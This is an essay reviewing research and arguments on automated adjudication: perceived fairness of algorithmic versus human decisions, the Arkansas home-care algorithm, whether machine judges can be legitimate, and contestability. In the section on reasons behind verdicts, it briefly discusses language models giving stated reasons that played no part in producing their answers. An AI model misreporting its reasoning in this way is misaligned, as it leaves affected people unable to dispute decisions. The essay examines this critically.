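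A machine has no motives to trust, but the person judged can still ask why the institution automated the decision, and a wish to catch errors is a better answer than a wish to save money on staff. Institutions can show respect through clear notices and enough time to reply. But the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Chen and colleagues quote, holds that legal procedure respects people by treating them as having "a view or perspective of their own" on how a norm applies to them. Software probably cannot regard anyone in this way. Of all the requirements of a fair process, this part of respect offers the strongest case for requiring a person. Whether fairness depends on it is a question for the moral case for human judges.

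### Fair, and seeming fair

Leventhal and Tyler described how people judge procedures. Their criteria are sensible, but a criterion is not right just because people use it. Beliefs about fairness still matter in practice. Research in Tyler's tradition has found that people who think an authority treated them fairly are more willing to accept its decisions and obey the law. Solum also grants that litigants' satisfaction should count when reformers compare procedures.

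The parties' satisfaction cannot be the test of a fair process. A judge who has taken a bribe can listen courteously to both sides, and the losing party may go home satisfied. If satisfaction were enough, hiding the bribe would make the trial fair. Similarly, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that designers of automated systems could add soothing but untrue explanations, or long hearings that never affect the algorithm's result.

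A machine's appearance can affect how people judge it, even though appearance doesn't make its decisions more accurate. Jang, Kang and Kang, in *Who made the decisions*, found that people rated human umpires' ball-and-strike calls as fairer and more credible than a robot umpire's, but viewed robot umpires more favourably when they seemed more human.

People may also see a fair process as unfair. *When AI is fairer than humans* (Miazek and Bocian, 2025) builds on earlier research suggesting that people tend to judge outcomes as fair when they benefit from them. A lawsuit usually has a loser, so even a faultless process may seem unfair to one of the parties.

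### John Smith's day in court

Most experiments on automated verdicts measure this sense of fairness. Chen and colleagues had 1,710 people in the United States each read a story about a man called John Smith. Depending on the version, he was denied a refund for a smudged $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drug charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable, meaning that someone could trace how much each factor had mattered. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story.

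| Change in the story | Effect on rating, first experiment | Effect on rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Interpretable decision instead of an opaque one | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, a hearing and an interpretable decision together raised perceived fairness as much as using an algorithm lowered it, so participants rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. The researchers call this "algorithmic offsetting". A human judge can also hold hearings and explain decisions, so the result does not show that people find an algorithm as fair as a human judge under the same procedure. Offsetting makes most sense where a court lacks the resources to give everyone a hearing before a person.

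Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the value of a hearing before a machine and one before a human, but the estimates for the machine were lower in both experiments, by 0.34 points in the first and 0.13 in the second. The precision-weighted average difference is about 0.17, with a margin of error of the same size. People evidently see some value in a hearing before a machine, but they may well value it somewhat less than one before a human.

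The kind of case affected the ratings more than the kind of judge did. The researchers estimated a rating of about 3.6 for a human arbitrator who refused the refund and about 4.4 for an algorithm that imposed the maximum prison sentence. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. Another possible reason is that readers thought John deserved his money back, because the story said he had seen the smudge and failed to wipe it off. If so, some of them rated the procedure lower because of its outcome.

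The researchers also tried to work out why people rated algorithms lower. They attributed about 29% of the gap to beliefs about accuracy, 27% to beliefs about thoroughness, 12% to beliefs about whether the judge understood John, and only 2% to beliefs about whether he had a voice. If this is right, the gap should shrink as people come to see machines as accurate. But the calculation assumes that no unmeasured attitude affects both these beliefs and the fairness ratings. A participant who dislikes computers, for example, might rate them lower on both accuracy and fairness.

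All of these results come from vignettes, short invented stories about someone else. No participant had lost money or liberty, or had tried to explain themselves to a computer deciding their case. Real litigants might find such a hearing more humiliating than readers imagine, or less. Vignettes also cannot show whether people would obey a verdict, since participants had nothing to obey. The link between fairness and obedience comes mainly from research on human authorities. The date also matters, because Chen and colleagues collected their data in 2020 and 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot.

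Individual ratings also varied widely around the averages. In the second experiment, the type of judge and the presence of a hearing together explained only about 3% of the variation in ratings. About one in five participants could not correctly say afterwards whether John had received a hearing, which probably reduced the hearing's measured effect.

### What a letter of refusal should say

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, studied giving reasons, a remedy that takes less effort than a hearing. Their 4,250 participants in Germany read about three people dealing with public authorities. An Afghan asylum seeker wanted to move from Cologne to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate wanted to do a master's in psychology. All three received refusal letters that either were signed by an official or stated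 that the decision was fully automated.

The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. Some gave none. Some said only that the authority had followed "the applicable regulations", which the researchers treated as a placebo, and others set out the general criteria without applying them to the case. The rest gave the criteria and a reason specific to the case, which was either causal or counterfactual. In the daycare story, the causal reason was that the centres the mother had chosen were full, and the counterfactual reason was that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

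Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and the treatment on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised this average compared with no reason, and how much lower automated letters still scored than human ones.

| Reason in the letter | Gain, human decision | Gain, automated decision | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
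| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| Causal | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |

An automated letter with a causal reason scored about 0.6 points higher than a human letter with no reason, so the explanation mattered more than whether the letter came from a human or an automated system. Individual reasons also raised scores for automated decisions more than for human ones. The remaining gap between the two was too small to distinguish from chance in the asylum and university stories, but it persisted in the daycare story.

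The placebo also raised ratings, although it gave applicants nothing they could use to check or dispute the decision. In the university story, when a human had signed, participants rated the placebo about as highly as a real reason. This is good evidence that a process can seem fairer without becoming fairer. An authority relying on such surveys might conclude that officials don't need to explain admissions decisions.

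The experiment also suggests that people struggle to separate process from outcome. Their ratings of the two were closely correlated, at 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. When participants say a procedure is unfair, they may partly mean that they wish the applicant had got the place.

### Adding a human

Many public bodies use software to advise officials, not to replace them. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 people in the United States about police patrols, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants did not learn how any case turned out, so disappointment with an outcome could not affect their answers. Each participant read about one of four arrangements in all three settings.

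| Who decides | Average fairness, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| A human alone | 4.89 |
| A human who always does their own analysis as well as consulting the algorithm | 5.20 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.64 |

People liked the thorough combination best, partly because they expected it to be more accurate. But they did not significantly distinguish between a human working alone and one who mostly followed the machine. Their dislike of the algorithm deciding alone did not depend on doubts about its accuracy. This seems hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that such doubts explain a good part of the gap. The findings may differ because of the cases used or the weaknesses of this kind of analysis.

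Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found no benefit from human oversight. They told 267 people about Kim, whose online application for a loan for a house or a holiday a bank had refused. They varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether a bank employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence, and whether Kim could contest the refusal. Kim could contest it either by objecting and adding new information or by asking a different person to decide again on the same information.

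Explanations made people think that the bank had informed Kim more fairly, and accounted for about 22% of the variation in those ratings that the other factors left unexplained. The chance to contest the refusal accounted for about 14% of the corresponding variation in ratings of procedural fairness, and the two ways of contesting it worked about equally well. Neither human oversight nor the size of the stakes made a measurable difference. Participants still thought that Kim had little voice, so being able to complain after a refusal evidently does not feel the same as being heard before it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for voice was −1.84 when Kim could not contest the decision and −0.81 when Kim could object and add information.

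The result on oversight is less of a contradiction than it looks. An employee who checks only doubtful cases resembles the official in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment who usually relies on the algorithm. That official scored 0.2 points higher than the algorithm alone, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. Yurrita and colleagues would probably have missed an effect that small with roughly 130 people in each group.

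Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) have since tested this in much larger experiments, reported in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Again, people considered an algorithm deciding alone less fair than a human judge. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal.

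Human review closed the whole gap among white and conservative participants but only part of it among black liberals. Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), which summarises an earlier stage of the research, reports that the gap itself was significantly smaller among black participants than among white ones. How people rate a machine depends partly on which humans they expect would decide instead. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an experiment in which black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had few black officers. They also cite a survey in which students thought an algorithm would handle university admissions more fairly than a committee.

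The paper on the 2026 experiments warns of "human-washing", in which token review makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. Participants responded to the presence of a reviewer but hardly at all to how much reviewing took place. A court could therefore satisfy most observers by having a judge skim each recommendation before signing it, and a serious error in a defendant's file might still send them to prison.

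## Arguments over whether automated adjudication can be legitimate

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. Most of the lawyers and philosophers who argue about machine judges want to know whether that belief would be true. A judge who signs a machine's recommendation after a glance may satisfy most onlookers, but the defendant can still ask why the sentence should bind him.

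Whether automated adjudication can be legitimate may depend on the kind of verdict. A tennis line call, a red card for a tackle with "excessive force" and a decision to end a disabled person's home care differ in how vague the norm is, how much is at stake and whether the person judged chose to take part. An argument that is plainly right about line calls may therefore be worthless for decisions about home care.

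*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes in detail a real case from Arkansas that is close to the last of these. Until 2016, nurses interviewed physically disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The nurses filled in a 286-question survey and decided how many hours of home care each person would get, up to 56 a week. The state's Department of Human Services then gave the decision to an algorithm, which sorted people into categories that determined their hours. Officials said that a computer would be cheaper and would not play favourites as a nurse might. The algorithm treated an amputee as having no foot problems. The people who sued had lost 43% of their care on average, and some severely disabled people spent hours alone without access to food, a toilet or medicine.

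### Treating like cases alike

The officials' remark about favouritism is a short form of a common argument for automation:

1. Fairness requires deciders to treat like cases alike.
2. Human deciders often treat like cases differently, because of tiredness, mood or prejudice.
3. A program applies the same criteria to every case.
4. Therefore automated verdicts are, in this respect, fairer than human ones.

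The second premise is hard to deny after the experiment in which elite referees punished the same tackles more severely in slow motion. But no two claimants are alike in everything, so someone has to decide which differences matter before any cases can count as "like". A program can respond only to differences recorded in its data. The Arkansas algorithm applied its criteria evenly, yet it allotted a person with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same care as a person with quadriplegia alone. Calo and Citron say that automation has replaced the possibility of human bias with a guarantee of systemic bias.

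A defender of automation can answer that Arkansas simply had a bad program. Adding dementia to the criteria would have corrected every affected case at once, whereas a department whose nurses overlook dementia has to retrain each of them. This advantage depends on somebody noticing the omission, and it is greatest where the relevant differences between cases are few and known beforehand, as they are under a rule.

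Consistency cannot give anyone the right to decide. A department that rejected every claim would be perfectly consistent. Consistency is a reason to choose a machine over a person when either could lawfully do the job, but the authority to decide must come from another source.

### Persuading expert readers

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a test of whether an AI system is good enough to act as a judge. He named the test after John Henry, the railway worker of American folk song who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers carry out the same ten tasks, and experts mark the results without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. The humans must come from the pool that the program would replace, so a program proposed for the Supreme Court would have to match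 experienced appellate judges.

For questions of law, the panel would judge an opinion by whether it persuades them. Volokh's argument is roughly this:

1. People should assess a decider by its results, whatever process produces them.
2. In deciding questions of law, a good result is a decision with an opinion that persuades expert readers.
3. An AI system might one day write opinions at least as persuasive as those of the judges it would replace.
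4. If it did, there would be little reason in principle to refuse it the power to decide.

Volokh would introduce automated judging in stages. Courts would first let the system draft opinions for judges to review. If judges kept finding the drafts persuasive, the system could move on to deciding cases, much as a magistrate judge may become a district judge. His main reservations are practical ones, about hackers and about litigants who exploit glitches.

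The second premise is the weakest. A skilled advocate can write a persuasive opinion for either side of a close case. If experts approve an opinion in favour of a tenant but would have approved an equally good one for the landlord, their approval does not show who should win. Volokh would have the system write the best argument for each result and pick the most persuasive. That works when one side's best argument is clearly stronger, but otherwise the choice may depend on whatever happens to move readers, and a system selected for its persuasiveness would be good at finding that. Volokh could fairly reply that lawyers also assess human judges by reading their opinions, and have no better test.

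Nobody seems to have run the test in this form. Tu and colleagues compared models' outcomes with those of real courts, but did not compare how persuasive their opinions were.

A system that passed Volokh's test would still lack a judge's legal authority, just as a law professor who writes better opinions than most judges has no power to send anyone to prison. Volokh accepts that AI judges would probably require constitutional changes, so his test is best understood as advice to lawmakers about whom or what to appoint.

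### A general right to a human decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court held that a risk score could not be the deciding factor in judging whether an offender can safely remain in the community.

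Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examined what could justify such a right:

1. A general right to a human decision needs a justification that applies across the whole range of decisions.
2. The plausible justifications are accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and exchanging reasons, the machine's lack of reasoned or individual consideration, and harm to other people.
3. None of these applies across the whole range.
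4. Therefore no general right to a human decision exists.

Huq's example on accuracy is Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The city gave it up in 2018 under community pressure, and people choosing where to look had a far lower hit rate. Huq also retells the story of Catherine Taylor, who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Her case seems to support a right to a human decision, but she needed someone to check the result, not necessarily to make the first decision. Huq argues that the two sides really disagree about when a human should be involved, since humans always are at some point.

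Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, among people given a 20% chance of missing their court date, about 20% miss it. Huq's proposed right is also meant to address due process, privacy and discrimination. It would apply only where machines are technically suitable, which means where officials make many similar decisions and have enough historical data. That includes welfare claims and bail but excludes many matters that courts now settle by trial.

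Calibration is a clear requirement for bail, because the defendant later either appears in court or does not, but it is much less clear for the other decisions on Huq's list. No later event shows that a claimant needed 40 hours of care rather than 30, although hospital admissions might show that 10 was too few.

The first premise is also a strong one. Different justifications could support a right to a human decision in different places, and together they might cover most of the decisions people care about. Shany (2023), writing about the same proposed right, describes how advocates have justified new human rights through moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. None of these requires a single principle that holds everywhere. Huq's argument therefore counts against a right that covers all decisions but leaves open a right that covers some.

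In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the European right to a human decision has failed both to ensure accuracy and to protect dignity, and that the law should support human agency by other means. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* concludes from Huq's work that people should insist on better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

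### Who was entrusted with the choice

The case against machine judges begins with the gap that a vague norm leaves:

1. A vague norm leaves part of the decision to whoever applies it.
2. The law entrusts that part to a particular official or agency.
3. If officials adopt a system that they cannot explain or adjust, its designers in effect make the choice.
4. Nobody with the power to do so entrusted the choice to the designers.
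5. Therefore the resulting verdicts lack authority.

Calo and Citron develop a version of this for American agencies. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, but the courts let Congress delegate much of it to agencies, mainly because they can build up expertise and respond flexibly to particular circumstances. An agency that automates without understanding its software gives up both advantages, and Congress might as well hire the software company itself. Calo and Citron object that the automated systems they examined involved almost no expertise, not that the agency relied on the wrong expert. A private contractor with nursing experience could still use discretion and give reasons.

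Their evidence comes largely from trials. In 2016 Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, sued the Arkansas department. In court he had the algorithm's author, Brant Fries, work through the case of one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, by hand. Fries found that the system had made a mistake nobody at the department had caught. He accepted that there were probably others but had no systematic way to find them. Officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked.

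A federal judge barred the department from automating care decisions until it could explain the reasons for them. A state judge later stopped it because, when it consulted the public about its new rules, it had not explained that an algorithm would replace human decision-makers. This ground is closer to the authorisation argument. The department tried to get round that ruling with an emergency rule, and the court held it in contempt.

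The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr are less troubled by delegation to machines. To build a machine-learning system, an agency has to specify what the system should maximise, and they think this supplies the guiding principle that US law requires of a delegation. An algorithm also has no interests of its own, unlike a private company. Calo and Citron reply that this confuses the legal test for delegation with the reasons for allowing it. Testimony at the Arkansas trial supports them. Fries said his team had used statistics to find out why one person costs more to care for than another. Even a perfect answer to that question would leave open how much care anyone ought to receive.

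This objection can be met if a legislature authorises the system and the agency consults the public properly and trains its staff. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) sets out what this might involve. Agencies would keep a file on each system's purpose, testing and versions. An update that effectively changed a rule would have to go through the same process as any other rule change, and courts would defer to an agency only if it had audited the system to a set standard. Caputo thinks AI could also make agencies easier to oversee, by helping courts and the public search huge records and find the assumptions behind a decision.

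Auditing requires people to do it, but Caputo reports that the government was cutting its expert staff while federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Calo and Citron also caution that their evidence comes from cases that reached court, which may be the worst ones or only the ones that somebody discovered.

When an agency uses a language model to decide cases, the company that trained the model has also made some of the choices that affect the outcome. Abiri points out that developers write the "constitutions" and safety rules that shape a model's answers, and argues that good internal procedures cannot make up for the public having no part in writing them. An agency that audited its own instructions to the model but not the model's built-in tendencies would check only some of what decides the case.

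### Reasons that produced the verdict

Suppose a department cuts a woman's care hours, explaining that her walking has improved, and she proves that it has not. The department should restore her hours if her walking was the real reason. But if the cut came from a program whose output depended on something else, and a language model wrote the explanation afterwards, her proof does not address the actual cause.

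1. A person bound by a verdict has a right to the reasons that led to it.
2. The reasons a model states may have played no part in producing its answer.
3. Someone who receives only such reasons cannot properly assess or dispute the verdict.
4. Therefore a verdict from such a model should not bind them.

Volokh's proposal conflicts with the first premise because he asks an AI judge only to give reasons supporting its decision, not to explain how it reached the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) that such reasons are not enough. Many disputes have several defensible outcomes, and which one is right depends partly on which one a proper process reaches, so adding a good argument afterwards does not make an improper process proper.

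The usual reply is that human judges rationalise too. A judge swayed by sympathy in the war-crimes appeal would be unlikely to say so in a written opinion. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that if human judges never act on the reasons they state, their verdicts are also defective, which is no argument for machines. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that the wider habit of using human failings to justify automation overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people.

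A better reply is that rerunning a case with one fact changed can check a program's stated reasons as well as expose hidden bias. If the woman's hours fall whether or not her file says her walking improved, the stated reason was false. The second premise is therefore a reason to test models before using them, and it rules out only models that fail or whose owners will not let outsiders test them.

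Juries pose a harder problem for the argument, since they bind people without giving reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi concedes that the point is powerful and sketches possible answers. One is that juries decide facts, which need no justification in terms of norms. Another is that each juror has real reasons but keeps them secret. The second answer is a large concession, because a defendant cannot dispute secret reasons.

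AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan to have AI draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would sign or revise each draft, and the state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who reads the evidence and comes to agree with a draft can honestly adopt its reasons, but in five minutes a referee can hardly do much more than find them plausible.

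### The syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's central argument would apply even to a fully transparent machine that always reached the right result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines two judges. One is a Martian with perfect knowledge of physics, who uses the position of every particle to predict exactly what a human judge would write. The other is a "syntax monster" that makes the same prediction from patterns in existing texts. Both order Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian can only describe particles and the monster can only describe patterns of words, so neither tells him why he *ought* to pay.

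1. Human decisions can rest at least partly on norms, and often do.
2. A decision that rests on no norm at all is undesirable.
3. AI decisions rest on correlations alone, and so on no norm.
4. Therefore AI decisions are undesirable in a way that human decisions need not be.

Despite the talk of syntax, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection concerns what the decision is based on, not whether machines understand what they write. Ebrahimi Afrouzi is willing to grant that they understand it fully, or even that they are conscious.

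The argument sets a very low standard for humans. A judge who applies a rule mechanically meets it, because "the rule requires it" is at least the right kind of answer to Tom's question. Ebrahimi Afrouzi admits in a footnote that a tyrant acting on a whim meets it too, and it would be strange if a careful machine could not.

The third premise is also doubtful. One can describe GPT-4o's behaviour in the war-crimes appeal both as correlating words and as responding to precedent. Neurons do not understand norms either, but Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects the parallel with human brains, arguing that human reasoning takes place at a higher level that does not reduce to neurons, whereas an algorithm's processes do reduce to events in its circuits. This claim about minds is contested, and the argument seems to need it, although Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that the argument assumes nothing about how brains work.

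Ebrahimi Afrouzi does not object to breathalysers or traffic lights, because they make no demands of their own. The law demands that drivers stop when the light is red, and the light is merely part of that demand. But a legislature could similarly say that disabled people shall receive whatever hours of care an algorithm calculates. Unless the exception for such devices covers only findings of fact, it would also exempt the machines that the argument is meant to exclude.

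Supporters of AI judges also point to slow and crowded courts. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that governments chose to underfund the courts, so backlogs and machines are not the only options. This is a good answer to a minister, but it is less useful to a claimant who has already waited a year and cannot change the budget.

### Judges who could themselves be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, object to machine judges even if the machines are more accurate than people:

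1. In a democracy, judging others is part of citizens' governing themselves.
2. The people who judge should therefore be open to judgment under the same process.
3. A machine cannot stand trial or suffer a punishment.
4. Therefore a machine should not judge people, however accurate it is.

Their main example is the criminal jury, where the juror and the defendant can each think that they might have been in the other's position. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once it has robot defendants.

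Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that reversibility matters because of the purposes it serves, and that a system with AI judges might serve them in other ways. One purpose is presumably to stop people from imposing burdens they will never have to bear. The people who commission a program can be subject to it even though the program cannot. Nearly all the West Point students rejected their own speeding software when faced with the prospect of being subject to it.

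Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) respond in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that reversibility makes mercy possible, and that mercy is essential to a humane legal system and cannot be automated even in principle. A program can reduce sentences for people in hardship, but if it does so for everyone who meets a condition, the reduction looks more like an entitlement than mercy. The argument is therefore strongest where the law lets a judge waive a deserved penalty. It applies much less to deciding whether someone deserved the penalty in the first place. Even a merciful judge may also be kinder to defendants who resemble the judge.

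### Each case on its own merits

Many people who want a human decision feel that an algorithm judges them by what other people did. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) calls the value at stake individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them.

1. Some decisions require individual justice.
2. A statistical system decides by generalising from earlier cases.
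3. Only human judgment can assess a case on its own merits.
4. Therefore a human should make the decisions that require individual justice.

The argument that each case should be judged on its individual merits conflicts directly with the argument for treating like cases alike, which depends on comparing cases. Anyone who accepts both has to say where each should prevail. Rules such as speed limits deliberately ignore individual merits, so a driver has no valid complaint that a speed camera ignored the empty road.

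Another possible objection is that people generalise too. A nurse who expects a patient with dementia to need help at night is relying on earlier patients. Binns can accept this, because a nurse can also notice something that no earlier case contained, such as that the patient's sister, who normally cooks for her, has just broken a wrist. The Arkansas system could not move people to another category even when their needs changed. No fixed set of categories, however large, can provide individual justice in this sense.

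Language models weaken the argument somewhat, since they can read a letter about the sister's wrist and take it into account. The third premise then has to mean that only a human's response counts as judgment. That claim needs further support, perhaps from Waldron's argument about respect. For now, the safest conclusion is that a system that decides individual need should at least be able to receive facts its designers did not foresee.

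### Agreeing to the machine

Consent can make a verdict binding even if every argument for automation fails. If two friends agree to settle a bet by tossing a coin, the loser has to pay, even though a coin can't understand the dispute or give reasons.

1. People who freely and knowingly agree to a process take on a duty to accept its results.
2. Professional players and the parties to an arbitration agree to the process that will judge them.
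3. Therefore its verdicts bind them, even if a machine makes the decision.

Some people can consent to automated adjudication more freely than others. Either company in a building dispute can turn down the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, while a tennis professional who dislikes electronic line calling may have to give up most of her income to avoid it. Her consent still gives the system some legitimacy, and more if players' representatives had a say in adopting it.

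Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, worries about governments using consent in the same way. He imagines a state offering disabled people an extra $20 a month in benefits if they let it search their social media for signs that they can work. If a machine-learning program then finds them fit to work, their benefits stop and they cannot appeal.

Pasquale argues that courts should refuse to enforce this bargain. In all but trivial or routine cases, he thinks due process should include a chance to explain one's case, a human decision-maker, an explanation and an appeal, and that people should not be able to sell these rights to the state. He relies partly on ordinary objections to unfair contracts. Someone who badly needs money now may undervalue a hearing they might need later, and nobody can sensibly price the risk of a program whose workings they cannot inspect.

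His more original objection is that each claimant who accepts the $20 makes refusing riskier for the others, a process economists call "unraveling". If a few job applicants put high grades on their CVs, the rest lose little by leaving theirs off. Once half of them list their grades, employers start to assume that the others have something to hide, so applicants with middling grades disclose theirs too, to avoid being taken for the worst. If most claimants accepted the $20, officials might likewise begin to wonder why the others were so keen to keep their right to a hearing, and a fraud-detection program might even start to treat refusal as a warning sign.

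A libertarian would reply that the power to give up a right is itself valuable, and that banning the deal leaves a willing claimant $20 a month worse off. US law already lets defendants give up a jury trial in exchange for a lighter sentence. Pasquale regards plea bargaining as a warning, because a prosecutor who threatens a hundred-year sentence can make almost any offer look attractive. The state has similar power over a claimant, since it decides how low the basic benefit is and how long people wait for it. Two companies in a building dispute do not usually have that kind of power over each other, so Pasquale's objection does not apply to their agreement.

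### The ball, the tackle and the care

The table shows how each argument fares for the three verdicts.

| Argument | Ball on the line | "Excessive force" | End of home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like cases alike | Strong | Some force | Only if the system can take in what matters |
| Persuading experts | Unnecessary | Could apply | Applies to the law, not to facts about need |
| No general right to a human | Holds | Holds | Leaves room for a specific right |
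| Authorisation | Easily met | Bars the machine for now | Bars it until officials adopt it properly |
| Real reasons | A measurement is enough | Weak | Strong |
| A basis in norms | Does not apply | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Reciprocity | Negligible | Weak | Some force |
| Individual justice | Does not apply | Some force | Strong |
| Consent | Supports the machine | Supports the referee | Absent |

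The objections to machine judges have little force against automated line calls. A tournament can make the system's reading decisive, just as traffic law makes a red light decisive, and the player's merits have no bearing on where the ball landed. Accuracy still matters, but engineers can check it against better instruments.

Footballers agree to laws that leave fouls to the referee's opinion, so for now their consent counts against having a machine judge tackles. If IFAB rewrote the law to give the decision to a machine, both consent and authorisation would count in favour of using one. The other objections would then be fairly weak, because referees owe players little explanation and are not liable to red cards themselves. A machine would need to take account of the match so far, as referees seem to. IFAB would also have to take responsibility for the examples used to teach the machine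 what "excessive" means, because no measurement could show that it had drawn the line in the right place.

For home care, the objections about reasons and individual justice reinforce each other. The person has not meaningfully agreed to the process, may depend on the care to eat, and can contest the decision only if the stated reasons are the real ones. Authorisation alone would not remove these problems. If a legislature made the algorithm's figure final by law, nobody could say that the vendor had taken a choice that belonged to someone else. The law would still be harsh, but voters could see who had made it. Calo and Citron similarly argue that agencies that want to cut care for certain people should say so openly instead of hiding the choice in software.

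These objections apply mainly to decisions against the claimant. Someone whose care hours increase has little need for mercy or a hearing, though taxpayers still have an interest in the decision being right. A department could therefore let software approve or increase care by itself and leave every refusal or cut to a nurse with the time and authority to disagree with the software. This would save the department less money, because cuts take the longest to decide properly.

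## Contestability: what a person needs to challenge a machine's verdict

Even if a department leaves every cut in home care to a nurse who can overrule the software, some cuts will be wrong. When a claimant loses hours by mistake, contestability is her practical ability to find out what went wrong and get someone to correct it. Most people who write about automated decisions think contestability matters, but they disagree about what it consists of.

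Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability narrowly, as giving the person judged information that supports a demand to revoke the decision. They use "revoke" to include correcting the decision, reviewing it or running the procedure again. They distinguish an overturn standard, under which the information must justify reversing the decision, from a triggering standard, under which it only has to show a serious possibility of error, so that someone must investigate. They adopt the triggering standard. This lower standard is sensible because the institution usually holds most of the evidence, and a layperson can seldom prove an error without it.

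*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) defines contestability much more broadly, as openness to human intervention throughout a system's life and a continuing dialogue between the system and the people it affects. Its framework includes built-in safeguards, interactive controls, explanations, a way for people to request intervention, and tools for outside scrutiny.

Each definition omits something that the other covers. Suppose a bank sends a refused applicant a complete record of its mistake but has nobody to handle complaints. She has all the information the narrow definition requires, yet the refusal still stands. Huang and Grote allow for this by calling the information only a "basis" for a demand, which also needs suitable laws and institutions. If the bank instead had a courteous complaints office but disclosed nothing, it would have much of the procedure in the broad definition,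 but the applicant would have little information with which to argue her case.

Huang and Grote prefer the narrow definition because deciding whether to use a model at all requires different information from disputing one of its decisions. Audits and test results, which experts have to produce, help with the first question. A person disputing a decision needs information about her own case, and usually has to find the error herself. The distinction is useful, but it fails when the same fault affects everyone. A claimant who shows that an agency's method is unlawful is using an argument about the whole system to dispute the decision in her own case.

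### A refused mortgage

In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage on the grounds that her debts are too high for her income. The real cause is an error, such as an out-of-date record. Some invented figures show why an explanation might not help her.

The bank lends only to people whose monthly debt payments are at most 40% of their income. Aisha earns £4,000 a month and pays £1,200, which is 30%. But the bank's file still lists a car loan that she has paid off, at £600 a month, and this raises her recorded ratio to 45%. Institutions often explain such refusals with a counterfactual, saying what would have changed the result. All of the following are true:

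- With an income of £4,500, she would have got the mortgage.
- With monthly payments £200 lower, she would have got the mortgage.
- With a ratio of 40% or less, she would have got the mortgage.

The statement about the ratio would alert Aisha to the error, because she can work out that hers is 30%. The other two suggest that the bank was right and that she falls slightly short. If she reads only the one about income, she may take on extra shifts to qualify for a loan she already qualifies for. All three describe the program accurately, but the error lies outside it. Software that searches for the smallest change will produce the helpful statement only by luck.

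The example also shows how contesting a decision differs from other things people confuse it with. An explanation shows Aisha how the result depended on the data. Recourse is a way to get a better result next time, such as earning more and reapplying, and it assumes the refusal was correct. Contesting the refusal means claiming that it was wrong and should not stand. An appeal is one formal procedure for doing so, usually after the decision, but there can be earlier opportunities. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* reports that in Austria a person can halt an automated administrative procedure before it finishes and ask for a human assessment.

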